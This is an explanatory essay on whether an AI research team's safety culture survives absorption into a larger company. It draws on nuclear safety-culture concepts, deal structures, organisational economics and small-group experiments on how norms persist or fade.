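# Whether safety culture survives when an AI research team is absorbed into a larger company

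## Safety culture and the ways a team is absorbed

Safety culture is the set of shared habits and expectations that determine how much weight an organisation gives safety when it conflicts with speed, cost or revenue. At an AI company, it shows in ordinary decisions, such as whether engineers finish testing a model for dangerous abilities before launch and whether a researcher who thinks the launch is a mistake tells their manager.

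Small teams began much of the important work in AI, and larger companies later took over many of them. Google bought DeepMind, a London laboratory, in 2014, and DeepMind's leaders then spent years negotiating over who would control their technology. Since 2024, Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta have taken in more teams, often without buying the companies that employed them. Each time, people with their own ideas about caution joined a larger company (the parent) that had its own priorities and the power to impose them. Whether the team's safety culture survives is a question more about organisations than about AI, and its vocabulary comes from nuclear power.

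### A term from Chernobyl

The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, a panel of outside experts that advises the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), introduced the term "safety culture" in its 1986 report on the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant. The term spread before people agreed on what it meant, so the panel defined it in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991). The definition is the set of characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, which establishes as an overriding priority that "nuclear plant safety issues receive the attention warranted by their significance".

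The panel also revised its explanation of the accident. Its 1986 report had stressed the operators' mistakes. In the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1993), the panel used newer Soviet studies to shift the emphasis to the faulty design of the reactor's control rods and safety systems, and it described failures of management and regulation across the Soviet nuclear industry. The operators had worked under priorities that other people set. *Much ado about safety culture* (2006) quotes the panel's revised verdict that the accident resulted from deficient safety culture "not only at the Chernobyl plant" but throughout the bodies that designed, ran and regulated Soviet reactors.

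The panel held that safety culture "flows down from actions by the senior management". If that is right, an acquisition puts a team's safety culture at risk even when every engineer stays in the same job, because the senior management has changed.

Cooper (2000), in *Towards a Model of Safety Culture*, pointed out that large companies rarely have one culture. Beliefs differ between divisions and workgroups, and a subculture can exist inside a company whose dominant theme is something else, such as production, so an absorbed team might stay cautious inside an incautious parent company. But Cooper also expected the dominant corporate culture, and events such as restructuring, to influence safety culture considerably, with some influence in the other direction.

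Cooper divided safety culture into psychological, behavioural and situational parts. RSSB's *A useful safety culture framework*, a guide from Britain's rail safety body, puts these in plain words as how people feel, what people do and what the organisation has. Applied to an AI team, they give three layers:

- What people value: how much risk they think acceptable, and for what gain.
- What they routinely do: their safety practices, such as evaluations of a model's abilities, red-team tests (in which staff or outsiders attack a model to find its failures) and published safety reports.
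- Who can stop a project.

The last layer, the power to stop, is narrower than Cooper's situational part, which also includes policies, procedures and communication systems. It deserves separate treatment because a buyer can acquire it on the day the deal closes, whereas values and routines take longer to change. It includes both formal authority, which is the legal or contractual right to make a decision, and real authority, which is effective control over that decision, whoever holds the right. A parent company may hold formal authority over a launch and still follow the lab's advice every time because nobody else understands the model.

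One layer of a safety culture can survive a takeover while another is lost. Researchers may still value caution and run every test while a product executive at the parent sets the release date regardless of the results. Or the parent may keep the lab's review process, meaning a required check that can change, delay or stop a project or release, while the reviewers learn to approve everything they are sent. The nuclear panel worried about this second case, and warned that good practices are not sufficient "if applied mechanically". Evidence that a practice survived a takeover is therefore not enough to show that the safety culture did.

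### Five ways to absorb a team

The form of the deal determines who employs the researchers afterwards and what happens to the old company's commitments. The table shows the usual pattern, but individual contracts can differ.

| Form | What the parent does | Employer afterwards | The old company's commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase with promised autonomy | Buys the company and promises the team some self-government | Usually the old company, now a subsidiary | Stay with the old company, which the parent now controls |
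| Purchase with full integration | Buys the company and merges its reporting lines, systems and goals with its own | The parent or one of its units | Pass to the parent if the two companies merge; otherwise stay in the subsidiary |
| Acqui-hire | Buys the company mainly to obtain its staff | The parent | Come with the purchase, though the product they concerned may close |
| Licence-and-hire deal | Licenses the technology and hires the leaders and many of the staff | The parent, under new contracts | Stay with the old company, which has lost the team |
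| Merger of two units | Combines two groups that it already owns | The parent or a subsidiary, as before | Legal ones stay where they were; each unit's own rules last as long as the parent keeps them |

Commitments differ in strength. When a buyer takes a company's shares, the company remains the same legal person, so its contracts and debts continue. Some promises to the public also continue, but they don't stop the new owner from writing different ones, as happened after Facebook bought WhatsApp. In 2014 the FTC, the US agency for consumer protection and competition, told both companies that WhatsApp had to keep its privacy promises to users whoever owned it, and that breaking them could violate federal law. The companies would need users' active consent before changing how they used data already collected. For data collected in future, the agency only recommended letting users opt out.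 In August 2016 WhatsApp announced its first new terms and privacy policy in more than four years, and campaign groups filed a complaint with the FTC (EPIC, 2016).

A laboratory's safety commitments are usually harder to enforce than WhatsApp's privacy promises. The FTC could step in because WhatsApp had made those promises to consumers, who had handed over their data. An internal rule that a committee must approve each release is not a promise to customers. A promise of autonomy is at best made to the founders, and how far they can enforce it depends on what the parties wrote down.

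Lawmakers have begun to address changes of ownership, but so far they mostly require developers to disclose who the owners are. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a provision that takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires a large developer to renew its disclosure to the state whenever ownership of a frontier model (one at or near the most capable level of its time) changes. The developer must identify its main owners, but the provision does not require anyone to state whether the previous owner's tests and reviews continue.

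In an acqui-hire, the buyer wants the engineers and little else. Sawicki's *Buying Teams* describes a buyer that purchases a start-up and then discards most of its assets. Coyle and Polsky's *Acqui-hiring* (2013), which draws on interviews about such deals, identifies the main point of negotiation as how to divide the price between the engineers and the outside investors. With the negotiation focused on money, the buyer can easily discard the start-up's review process along with its other assets.

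In a licence-and-hire deal, nobody buys the company. As Fridman (2026) describes this "reverse acquihire" in *When a Mass Resignation Becomes a Merger*, the founders and key employees resign together, and the larger company hires them at once. It also pays what is left of the start-up for a non-exclusive licence to its technology, and most of that money goes to the investors. When Microsoft made such a deal with the chatbot company Inflection in March 2024, nearly all of Inflection's seventy employees moved to Microsoft. Microsoft paid $620 million for the licence and $30 million for an agreement not to sue. The remaining company appointed new leaders and turned to selling to businesses.

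This form can affect safety culture in two ways. First, the parent and the founders choose who comes, and the start-up's safety specialists may or may not be included. Nearly everyone left Inflection, but only about two-thirds of Adept's staff and about a quarter of the staff at the robotics company Covariant moved to Amazon. Second, the team is separated from the old firm's commitments. The old firm keeps its published policies but has few staff left to carry them out, and the team arrives at the parent with no legal tie to those promises, so a commitment can lapse without anyone breaking it. Even New York's renewal rule might not cover such a deal, because the start-up licenses its model and still owns it.

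Competition authorities have started to treat these hiring deals as mergers. Britain's merger regulator, the CMA, ruled that Microsoft's hiring of the Inflection team fell within its powers, but found no realistic prospect of a substantial loss of competition. In the United States, the FTC's chairman said in January 2026 that the agency was beginning to examine such hiring, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Is Scrutinizing Big Tech Talent Acquisitions, FTC Chief Says* (2026). These inquiries concern market power, so a regulator can clear a deal without asking whether the team kept its safety checks.

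A merger of two units under one parent attracts even less outside attention. Google already owned both DeepMind and Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, when it combined them in 2023. Such a merger has no seller who could demand a promise about safety as a condition of the sale, but it can change a team's daily work as much as a purchase does.

### What an outsider can look for

The nuclear panel saw little use in asking organisations about their safety culture, because it predicted that they would all answer, "But this is what we do already". AI companies give outsiders a similar answer in their published safety policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 75% for having a strong risk culture, citing a mention in its policy document of embedding risk-aware practices in daily work. A new owner could change how the team works without changing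 that document.

The panel's own solution was to accept that attitudes are intangible and to look for their tangible results. It drew up a long list of questions for nuclear organisations. Six signs, most of them with a close relative on that list, suit an absorbed AI team:

- Who stays. The founders matter here, and so do the people who ran the safety work. Early loyalty is weak evidence, because, as Kim notes in a study of start-up acquisitions, employees typically receive stock options that vest over three to four years. A researcher who is still there after eighteen months may be waiting for the shares. One who is still there in year six probably is not.
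- To whom the safety team reports. The panel wanted large organisations to have an independent safety unit that reported to senior management, and it asked how the standing of the senior safety manager compared with that of other department heads.
- Whether review can block a release. For a power plant, the panel asked what managers do when safety considerations delay a start-up. The best evidence at an AI company is a launch that reviewers actually delayed or stopped. A power that nobody has ever used may not exist.
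- What the team publishes. The panel asked research organisations whether they had a policy of regular publication in peer-reviewed journals. For an AI team, safety reports and evaluation results count as well as papers.
- What resources the team gets, which for AI research means computing power as well as staff and money.
- What happens to those who object. Dissent is open disagreement by staff with a decision, through internal channels, petitions, public statements or resignation. The panel asked whether managers reward people who raise concerns and recognise them publicly.

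European rule-makers have since adopted similar signs. The EU's code of practice for providers of general-purpose AI models includes a commitment to a "healthy risk culture". According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, this means among other things that companies let staff challenge decisions about serious risks and do not retaliate against employees who take concerns to the authorities. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, lists another example from the code, internal reporting channels that staff actually use and where reports get a proper response.

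### Reading a change after a takeover

If all six signs get worse in the three years after a purchase, the new owner may not be the cause, because the whole market may have changed in that time. Competitors may have started releasing models faster, leading every laboratory to shorten its tests, whether or not it had been bought. Laws can have the opposite effect on all of them. New York's RAISE Act will require large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and adhere to them from January 2027 (Davis Polk, 2026). An absorbed laboratory that publishes its first framework that month will be doing so because of the law, so its parent company deserves no special credit.

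The usual remedy is to compare the absorbed team with one that stayed independent. Take an invented case in which a laboratory's safety review lasted eight weeks before the purchase and three weeks after it, while at an independent rival the review fell from eight weeks to four over the same years. The change to put down to the purchase is the difference between the two changes:

(3 − 8) − (4 − 8) = −1 week

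The raw drop of five weeks would have overstated the owner's effect fivefold. The corrected figure of one week still assumes that the two laboratories would have changed by the same amount without the purchase. Teams that sell may differ from other teams beforehand, for instance because they badly need money or already want to make products. The purchase may also have frightened the rival into hurrying, in which case one week is too low.

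A record built from press coverage will also tend to exaggerate decline, because resignation letters and leaked memos reach the newspapers, while review meetings that continue as they did before the sale and launches that reviewers quietly delay do not. Comparing departures with team size helps a little, since five departures are half of a safety team of ten but a small fraction of a team of two hundred. News stories often leave out the team's size.

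An absence of complaints is also hard to interpret. Cooper observed that a company's accident rate can fall simply because incentive schemes discourage staff from reporting accidents, and staff at a laboratory where nobody objects may be contented or frightened. To settle such questions, someone has to look inside the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that third parties verify developers' safety claims with deep, secure access to non-public information. Without that access, a documented change in a reporting line or a review rule is better evidence than any number of anonymous complaints, and much better than an absence of complaints.

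## Theories of what happens to norms and authority under a new owner

Economists and management scholars developed the relevant theories with coal mines, car makers, small technology firms and railways in mind. Most of these theories predict that an AI team that wants to stay careful will lose something after an acquisition, though they disagree about what and how soon. Some also give reasons to expect that a parent company will make the team safer.

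### Who decides what the contract left out

An agreement to buy an AI laboratory can fix a price and promise a research budget, but it cannot list every model the laboratory will build or every danger those models will bring. In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986), Grossman and Hart argued that the owner has the right to decide whatever such a contract leaves out. They described ownership as the purchase of these leftover rights, which the other party then loses.

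Hart (2017), in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, explained the idea with a power plant that settles next to a coal mine and signs a long contract for coal. Ten years later, the coal's ash content turns out to matter. Coal with a lot of ash is cheaper to dig but more expensive to burn, and the contract doesn't mention ash. Bringing coal from another mine would cost too much, so the mine can charge a high price for cleaner coal. If the power plant buys the mine, it can order the cleaner coal. But the mine's manager, who used to be free to try out ideas for running the mine better, is now an employee who has to ask a boss. The boss can veto an idea or take part of the gain, so she has less reason to come up with ideas.

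The theory applies to a safety test as it does to the manager's idea. Before the sale, the founders of an AI lab can hold back a model for three weeks while they run the test. Afterwards, the parent can refuse to wait, unless the purchase contract specifically protects the test and somebody is willing to enforce it. The theory therefore predicts that when the deal closes, the parent gains control of customs, verbal understandings, and every decision about dangers that nobody foresaw. In AI there are many such decisions, because a rule written for one generation of models may not cover what the next one can do. Researchers who expect the parent to veto a test also have less reason to spend a year developing it.

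The theory is about control over things, such as mines and machines, and people can be an exception. Hart noted that buying the mine would achieve little if nobody could replace its manager, because she could demand a huge pay rise before agreeing to change the coal. Leading AI researchers are sometimes that hard to replace, and a parent company that wants to keep them may tolerate their caution. But this protects researchers only as individuals, and the person who designs the models may be hard to replace when the person who tests them for dangers is not. Even the designer's protection weakens as colleagues at the parent company learn the work.

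A contract can also make control depend on events. Hart described start-up deals, studied by Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg, in which the investor takes full control if the company performs badly and the founder regains control as it does better. An AI lab's founders could ask for a similar clause that hands release decisions to a safety board once a model's dangerous abilities pass some threshold. That threshold would be much easier to dispute than the figures used in the investors' clauses, such as earnings and net worth, which an outsider can check.

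Tirole (1999) wrote that almost every economist would accept that real contracts are, or appear, quite incomplete, but also noted concern that the field had no consensus on how to model them.

### Formal and real authority in numbers

Ownership settles only who holds formal authority, the right to decide. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models how a principal can hold that right while the agent who works for her holds real authority. In an acquisition, the parent company is the principal and the absorbed team is the agent.

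The parent and the team must choose one project from several that look alike at first. Some are bad enough that a party who has learned nothing would rather do nothing than guess. The parent has probability E of learning what every project is worth, and the team has probability e. Each can raise its own probability by working harder. If the parent knows, it picks its favourite. If only the team knows, it proposes its own favourite, and the parent approves because any other choice would be a guess. If neither knows, they choose no project.

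Let B be the parent's profit from its favourite project and b the team's private benefit from its own. The two partly want the same things, so the parent expects a fraction α of B from the team's favourite, and the team expects a fraction β of b from the parent's. After subtracting the costs of effort, gP and gA, their payoffs are:

Parent: E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − gP(E)

Team: E·β·b + (1 − E)·e·b − gA(e)

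The product (1 − E)e, which appears in both lines, is the probability that the team's choice prevails, so it measures the team's real authority. Suppose a busy parent company informs itself about only one decision in ten, while the team understands eight in ten, and the parent then starts to pay attention.

| Situation | Parent informed (E) | Team informed (e) | Team's choice prevails | Nobody informed |
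|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy parent | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.18 |
| Attentive parent, team works as before | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Attentive parent, team eases off | 0.7 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.22 |

The team's real authority falls from 0.72 in the first row to 0.24 in the second, even though the contract is unchanged. It then falls further because the team chooses its own effort. Knowing more gives the team a better chance of getting its way, so it works until the cost of a little more effort equals the gain, (1 − E)b. That gain shrinks by two-thirds when E rises from 0.1 to 0.7. The third row assumes, for illustration, that the team's cost grows with the square of e, so e also falls by two-thirds and real authority drops to 0.08.

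The last column, which shows how often nobody understands a decision, matters just as much for safety. This becomes rarer when the parent first pays closer attention, but once the team eases off, it becomes more common than it was at the start. It does no damage in the model, because nothing happens in that case, but a company trying to match a competitor's launch might go ahead anyway. A researcher who tests AI models out of conviction may keep working just as hard, and then the second row is the better guide.

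The parent also chooses how much effort to put into examining projects, and it adds effort until the cost of a little more equals (1 − αe)B. It therefore puts in more effort when more profit is at stake, when it expects less from the team's choices and when the team knows less. A laboratory can have wide freedom as a side project and lose that freedom by succeeding, which is why Google's growing interest in AI matters for DeepMind.

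Aghion and Tirole also listed conditions that leave real authority with subordinates. A boss with many units has little time for each, and one who needs an answer quickly checks less. A patient boss may build a reputation for overruling staff only in important matters, to keep them motivated. If a decision is hard to reverse, she will let it stand unless the stakes are high. Five quiet years of autonomy at an absorbed lab are therefore poor evidence of what the parent will do about the lab's first really valuable product.

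Overload and urgency can also work against safety. In a launch review, a product division typically proposes a launch and safety reviewers can refuse it, so the reviewers are in the boss's position. If they have thirty launches to review in a month, and a competitor's release is due on Friday, they will approve most of what they see, so they lose real authority even though they keep their formal authority.

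The model also applies to warnings. If the team shares a fact that makes it easier for the parent to investigate, the parent is more likely to become informed and may then overrule the team. A subordinate team therefore gains from sharing only if β is larger than e. With e at 0.8, a team gains from sharing if it expects nine-tenths of its benefit from the parent's favourite project, but not if it expects half. In the basic model, an independent team never loses by sharing, because nobody can overrule it. An acquisition can thus stop information from passing between two sides that distrust each other, even if the parent has never punished anyone for raising a concern.

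Aghion and Tirole's model omits several things that matter for safety. Harm to the public counts only if the parent or the team cares about it, so the outcome the team wants is not always the safer one. Each side's preferences stay fixed, although Aghion and Tirole mentioned that a principal could use recruitment and training to bring staff closer to her own aims. The basic version also leaves out the possibility that staff quit.

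### What the new owner pays for

A parent company can use pay to change what researchers do without overruling anyone. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models employees who divide their effort among several tasks, only some of which are easy to measure. A bonus for a measurable task draws effort away from the others. Teachers whose pay depends on test results, for example, may neglect students' curiosity and creative thinking. This explains why an employer might pay a flat wage even when it has good measures of output and its staff respond strongly to bonuses.

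An engineer who works forty hours a week for a flat salary might spend fifteen of them looking for ways a model could fail, because she finds the work interesting and thinks it matters. If the new parent company then introduces a bonus for each feature shipped on time, every hour of testing costs her the bonus she could have earned by working on features. She might cut her testing to eight hours, even though she cares about safety as much as she did before.

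Safety work is unusually exposed to this effect because its best result, the absence of an accident, is hard to measure. A parent company could pay for safety too, for example by counting completed tests, but staff would then have a reason to run many quick tests and avoid the slow investigation that might find something new. Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedy was to put hard-to-measure tasks in one job with weak incentives and measurable tasks in another with strong ones. At an AI company, this would mean a separate safety team on flat salaries. Its members would have time to look for failures, but the engineers who build the model might come to think of failures as somebody else's job.

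Whether a purchase increases the pressure to ship depends on how people earned their money before it. A founder who owns a fifth of a start-up has a strong reason to ship. The same person holding shares in a trillion-dollar parent can hardly affect the share price with one launch, so the pressure may ease, unless bonuses and promotions depend on launches. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny reached a similar result for prisons in *The Proper Scope of Government*. They found that private contractors have stronger reasons than government employees both to improve quality and to cut costs. Contractors typically cut costs too far because they ignore the damage to any quality that the contract cannot specify. By the same reasoning, a founder who becomes an employee has less to gain from either skipping a safety test or inventing a better one.

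### Keeping a team close and keeping it different

A large company that buys a small technology firm wants to use what the firm already makes, which requires the two to work together. It also wants the firm's future inventions, which may depend on leaving it alone. The management paper *Organizing for innovation* (Zollo, Puranam and Singh, 2006) called this the coordination-autonomy dilemma and found that integration hurts new products most right after the purchase.

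Philippe Haspeslagh and David Jemison had earlier given buyers advice on this dilemma in *Managing Acquisitions* (1991). They asked how much the two firms must depend on each other for the deal to pay off, and how much the acquired firm's abilities depend on its staying separate. When mutual dependence is high and the need for autonomy is low, they recommended absorption, merging the two firms completely. In the reverse case they recommended preservation, in which the parent protects the acquired firm and mostly leaves it alone. When both needs are high, they recommended symbiosis, in which the firms start apart and gradually integrate.

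An AI laboratory bought for its research fits preservation at first and moves towards symbiosis or absorption as its models go into the parent's products. The parent gives the lab autonomy to protect its inventiveness, which incidentally protects its safety culture too. If the parent no longer needs that autonomy for research, it has no evident reason to keep it for safety.

Some labs may escape this. *Integrating Acquired Capabilities* reports that dependence between the two firms motivates integration, but that common ground from before the deal offers another way to coordinate. If a lab and a parent's product division already use the same tools and agree on what a failed test means, they can release a model together without merging their reporting lines.

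Afsaneh Nahavandi and Ali Malekzadeh looked at the staff rather than the structure in *Acculturation in Mergers and Acquisitions* (1988). They borrowed four modes of contact between cultures from cross-cultural psychology. The mode the acquired staff prefer depends on whether they value their own culture and whether they admire the buyer's. In the mode Nahavandi and Malekzadeh called "integration", both groups keep their identity and exchange some practices. The table below uses "exchange" for this mode to avoid confusion.

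| Mode | Staff want to keep their own culture | Staff admire the parent's culture | Likely result for safety habits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange | Yes | Yes | The team keeps most of its habits, and some spread to the parent |
| Separation | Yes | No | The team keeps its habits and stays apart |
| Assimilation | No | Yes | The team adopts the parent's habits, good or bad |
| Deculturation | No | No | The old habits fade and nothing replaces them |

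The buyer's preferred mode also depends on how much cultural variety it tolerates and how closely the two businesses are related. Nahavandi and Malekzadeh expected the most stress where the two sides want different modes. An AI lab and a technology company are in closely related businesses, so a parent that wants a single culture will push for assimilation. A lab that is proud of its caution will want separation, or at most some exchange of practices, and the theory predicts open conflict. Conflict at least shows that the lab's staff still have habits to defend. Under deculturation they no longer object, even if they still fill in the old safety forms.

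### Leaving, objecting and staying

Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) considers the possibility of quitting, which Aghion and Tirole's basic model leaves out. Hirschman, an economist, asked what people do when an organisation they belong to or buy from gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or complain and try to change it, which he called voice. Loyalty makes people slower to leave, which gives voice more time to work.

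Exit can strengthen voice, because managers listen more carefully to a researcher who could easily find another job. But it can also destroy voice, because the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave. Hirschman had noticed this with the Nigerian railways, which stayed bad despite competition from lorries. The customers most likely to complain had switched to lorries, and the lost revenue put little pressure on the railways because the state covered their losses.

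Suppose that six members of a ten-person safety team would object to a rushed launch. If four of them resign, only two of the remaining six would object, so the objectors become a minority without the parent company dismissing anyone. The company can then hire four capable replacements who took the job knowing how it works, and the team will have ten members again but a different view of acceptable risk.

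AI researchers with good offers elsewhere can leave easily, so Hirschman's theory predicts that they will object loudly for a short time and then take their objections outside the company. Unvested shares delay their departure, but staying for money is different from loyalty in Hirschman's sense, and someone waiting for shares to vest has a reason to avoid trouble.

Hirschman also saw how people can become trapped in an organisation that harms everyone. Unlike a customer who stops buying a bad car, an official who resigns over a war still has to live with the war's effects. Members may therefore stay to prevent something worse, and the worse things get, the more necessary they feel. A safety researcher can reason this way about a dangerous model for years. The reasoning may be right, but it is also convenient for anyone who wants to keep their salary, and managers who know that a critic will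 never leave can ignore the criticism without risking a resignation.

### Why a parent might make a team safer

A start-up close to running out of money has a strong reason to launch what it has, while a rich parent can pay for another month of tests and the computing power to run them. The parent may also have more to lose. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion of damage, and a $1 million test would remove the risk. A start-up with $20 million in assets can lose no more than that, so its expected loss is $200,000 and the test isn't worth buying. The test is worth buying for a parent that would have to pay the full damages, because its expected loss is $10 million.

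The argument depends on who pays for damage. If the start-up survives as a subsidiary, limited liability may protect the parent. Aghion and Tirole described the legal view that a principal with direct power to intervene should also be liable for damage the agent cannot pay for. They reported growing support among legal specialists for considering real authority, or effective control, as well. Such a rule would make parents with effective control more careful, but it would also give some parents a reason to stay out of the subsidiary's decisions.

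Reputation has a similar effect. Aghion and Tirole observed that companies have traditionally kept central control over decisions that affect the whole firm's image. A chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice can damage the reputation of its parent's other products, a risk that a start-up with no other products does not face. This risk should make the parent strict about harms that the public will notice and trace to it. Concern for reputation protects much less against harms that appear slowly or that nobody can attribute, and it may tempt a company to hide a problem it could have fixed.

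Large companies also bring lawyers, auditors, security staff and written procedures. Whether these help depends on the kind of danger. Aghion and Tirole distinguish their model from models of monitoring, in which both sides know beforehand what counts as wrong, as with embezzlement or tax evasion, and closer supervision makes people behave better. In Aghion and Tirole's model, staff have to discover something nobody knows yet, and closer supervision discourages them from looking. A parent company's compliance department should therefore be good at making sure that engineers protect user data and complete every required test, but it may do harm when the task is to find an ability in a new AI model that isn't on any checklist.

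A parent can also use its formal authority well without understanding the model. In a variant Aghion and Tirole sketched in a footnote, the principal knows that one project would cause a loss but doesn't know which. She can refuse to approve anything until the agent gives her verifiable information ruling out the harmful one. An AI parent could do the same by demanding evidence of safety before each release. This works only if the parent can check the evidence itself.

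Autonomy is not always good for safety, either. A lab may keep its founders, review committee and cautious habits while the parent's product division uses a model developed elsewhere to build a chatbot for a hundred million people. The lab's safety culture survives, but the chatbot's users don't benefit from it. If the parent had merged the two groups, the lab's researchers would have had to argue with product managers about every launch and would have lost many of those arguments, but they would at least have been present when the company decided what to release.

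## Laboratory experiments on merged groups and inherited norms

Researchers cannot randomly assign AI laboratories to buyers, but they can run similar experiments with students. They have merged tiny groups, replaced group members one at a time, and surrounded single participants with confederates, who secretly work for the experimenter. The tasks are trivial, and no participant has had to decide whether to release a dangerous product. But the experimenter knows exactly what each group believed beforehand and what changed.

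### Merging two small firms

Weber and Camerer, in *Cultural Conflict and Merger Failure*, put students into two-person "firms" whose members looked at the same sixteen photographs of offices. In each round, the experimenter pointed out eight of the photographs in a certain order to one member, the manager. The manager described them aloud so that the other member, the employee, could pick the same eight in the same order. Both earned more for finishing faster. They swapped roles every round for twenty rounds.

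Early descriptions ran to several sentences, but the pairs developed a private shorthand, which represented culture in the experiment. One pair first described a picture as two men and a woman looking at charts on computers, and later just said "PowerPoint". Another pair called a picture "Uday Rao", after a professor they both knew who resembled someone in it. The average time per round fell from 249 seconds to 48.

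Weber and Camerer then merged the two firms in each session. One member of the acquiring firm became the permanent manager, the other stayed as an employee, and one person from the acquired firm joined them. The average time jumped to 130 seconds. Over the first five merged rounds it was 111 seconds, compared with 52 in the last five rounds before the merger. The time rose in all eleven sessions. By the last five merged rounds, the average had fallen to 61 seconds. Five control groups that had three members from the start were as fast as the pairs, so the extra person does not explain the slowdown. Researchers who study conversation have also found that pairs with their own codes lose efficiency when they combine into groups of three.

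Before the merger, participants saw both firms' past times and guessed how long the merged firm would take. The average guess was 69 seconds and the actual average was 86. Of 43 guesses, 33 were too optimistic.

Afterwards, participants blamed each other, as their ratings of one another's ability on a nine-point scale showed. Acquired employees rated their old partner 6.7 and their new manager 4.8. Employees of the acquiring firm rated their familiar manager 7.3 and the newcomer 6.2. The managers also rated the newcomer lower, but the difference could have been due to chance. People on the acquiring side rated the newcomer as less able even though they agreed that the newcomer had the harder job.

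Something similar could easily happen after an AI lab joins a large company. A safety researcher who reports that a model "failed an evaluation" may mean the launch has to stop, while a product manager hears there is a bug to fix next month. Each may then decide the other is incompetent. Weber and Camerer suspected that managers who could fire people, and employees who could quit, would do so too hastily, because they would underestimate how much practice helps.

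But the experiment measured how fast the merged firms worked, and its participants had no reason to care which name a picture got. In a conference draft, *Organizational codes in the lab*, Camerer and Weber (2003) explained that they studied codes because a group can create one quickly, whereas values are harder to create in a laboratory. They also acknowledged that their participants all shared one goal. A lab and its parent company may have different goals, and so disagree about a launch even when they understand each other perfectly.

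The same draft tentatively reports that groups in which one person invented all the names in the shared vocabulary earned more than groups that took turns, but their members were less satisfied. In a follow-up, the groups that took turns contributed more to a common pool. A parent company that imposes its own definitions of "safe" and "ready" might therefore get quick agreement but lose some of the goodwill that reviewers need when they ask a product team to wait.

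Weber and Camerer's students had no say in whether to merge. In *Code Creation in Endogenous Merger Experiments*, Feiler and Camerer (2010) let participants bid the extra pay they would want for joining a merged group, and the two lowest bidders joined. On the whole, participants judged the cost of merging fairly accurately, but those who joined had been too optimistic, which Feiler and Camerer called an "organizational winner's curse".

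Suppose that joining costs each person $5 in lost earnings, and that four people guess the cost at $2, $4, $6 and $8. Their average guess is right, but if everyone bids what they guessed, only the people who guessed $2 and $4 join, and both lose money. Founders who agree to sell a laboratory, and researchers who follow them in a licence-and-hire deal, select themselves in much the same way. Their confidence that the team's habits will survive is weak evidence, since people who expected trouble were more likely to stay out.

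### Replacing members one at a time

A team can also lose its norms without any clash, as members leave and others replace them. Early experiments on this used an optical illusion in which a stationary point of light in a dark room seems to move. Since nobody can measure the movement, people rely on one another's estimates.

Jacobs and Campbell used the illusion in 1961 to plant a false norm. Without confederates, participants thought the light moved about 4 inches, but the confederates said 15 or 16. The version with the most confederates began with three of them and one real participant. After each set of judgments, a newcomer replaced one person, which counted as a generation, and eventually only real participants remained. Mesoudi and Whiten (2008) report in *The multiple roles of cultural transmission experiments in understanding human cultural evolution* that clear traces of the planted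 norm lasted about four or five generations after the last confederate left. Estimates then returned to those of groups without confederates.

This happened partly because each newcomer guessed a little lower than the people they had learned from. A safety norm could fade in the same way. If a lab tests its models for six weeks, a new hire may think five and a half is enough, and the next hire, who learns from that one, may settle on five. Because nobody decides to weaken the rule, an outsider could not trace the change to a decision.

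MacNeil and Sherif, in *Norm change over subject generations as a function of arbitrariness*, argued that the norm Jacobs and Campbell had planted was unusually fragile because it was far from what people would have said on their own and allowed almost no variation. MacNeil and Sherif planted two norms with wider ranges and followed each for eight generations after the confederates left. The table gives the share of all judgments that stayed inside the planted range.

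| Generation without confederates | Planted range of 9–15 inches | Planted range of 15–21 inches |
|---|---|---|
| First | 91% | 63% |
| Fourth | 72% | 5% |
| Eighth | 27% | 2% |

If the longest-serving member left each time, nobody in the fourth generation had ever heard a confederate. The milder norm remained strong among people who had learned it second-hand, while the extreme one had nearly vanished. The study was small, with two groups of teenage boys for each norm, but the difference in how well the norms survived was large.

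MacNeil and Sherif called a norm arbitrary to the extent that it differs from what a group would settle on under present conditions without being taught by older members. By that definition, an acquisition can suddenly make a norm more arbitrary. Six weeks of testing may seem natural in a research laboratory that sells nothing, but new staff at a company that launches a product every quarter might settle on one week if left to themselves. Testing time could then fall much further from the old norm.

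Groups also tend to drop norms that are a nuisance to follow. MacNeil and Sherif describe a 1971 experiment by Weick and Gilfillan in which three players who could not communicate each named a number, trying to make the numbers add up to a target. Some groups started with a complicated procedure and others with an easy one, and the experimenters taught each newcomer the group's procedure. Groups with the complicated procedure had switched to an easier one by the fourth generation, while the easy procedures lasted for all eleven generations. A lab's most laborious tests could therefore disappear even if the parent company gives every new engineer the lab's testing manual.

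Other experiments found conditions that help norms last. Mesoudi and Whiten describe one by Schotter and Sopher in which successive pairs of players had to agree on one of two options, though the two players preferred different ones. Players who received advice from their predecessors settled into long-lasting conventions, while those who saw only a record of earlier choices kept changing. A safety team's successors would be in a similar position to the second group if most of the team left in the same month, because they would have the minutes of its meetings but nobody to explain them.

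When Zucker repeated the light experiment in 1977, participants passed on the planted norm more faithfully if the instructions stressed that they belonged to an organisation. A lab that keeps its own name after a purchase might pass on its norms more faithfully for the same reason, although new hires also belong to the parent company and may pick up the parent's norms just as faithfully.

Uncertainty can also help a tradition persist. Caldwell and Eve (2014), in *Persistence of Contrasting Traditions in Cultural Evolution*, ran twenty chains of five people who built towers from spaghetti and modelling clay and earned more for taller ones. Each builder saw photographs of two earlier towers, and the first photographs in each chain showed a design the experimenters had planted. In half the chains, builders heard that their tower would have to survive structural tests before anyone measured it.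 The tests were fictitious, but expecting them made builders copy more. In those chains, the last three builders kept an average of about 2.2 of the planted design's four features, compared with about 1.3 in the other chains.

The benefit of a safety test is also hard to predict, so staff who can't tell whether a test is worth the time may keep doing it because their predecessors did. The same caution would preserve a parent company's bad habits, and it would do little to protect a test when everyone can see how much it delays work.

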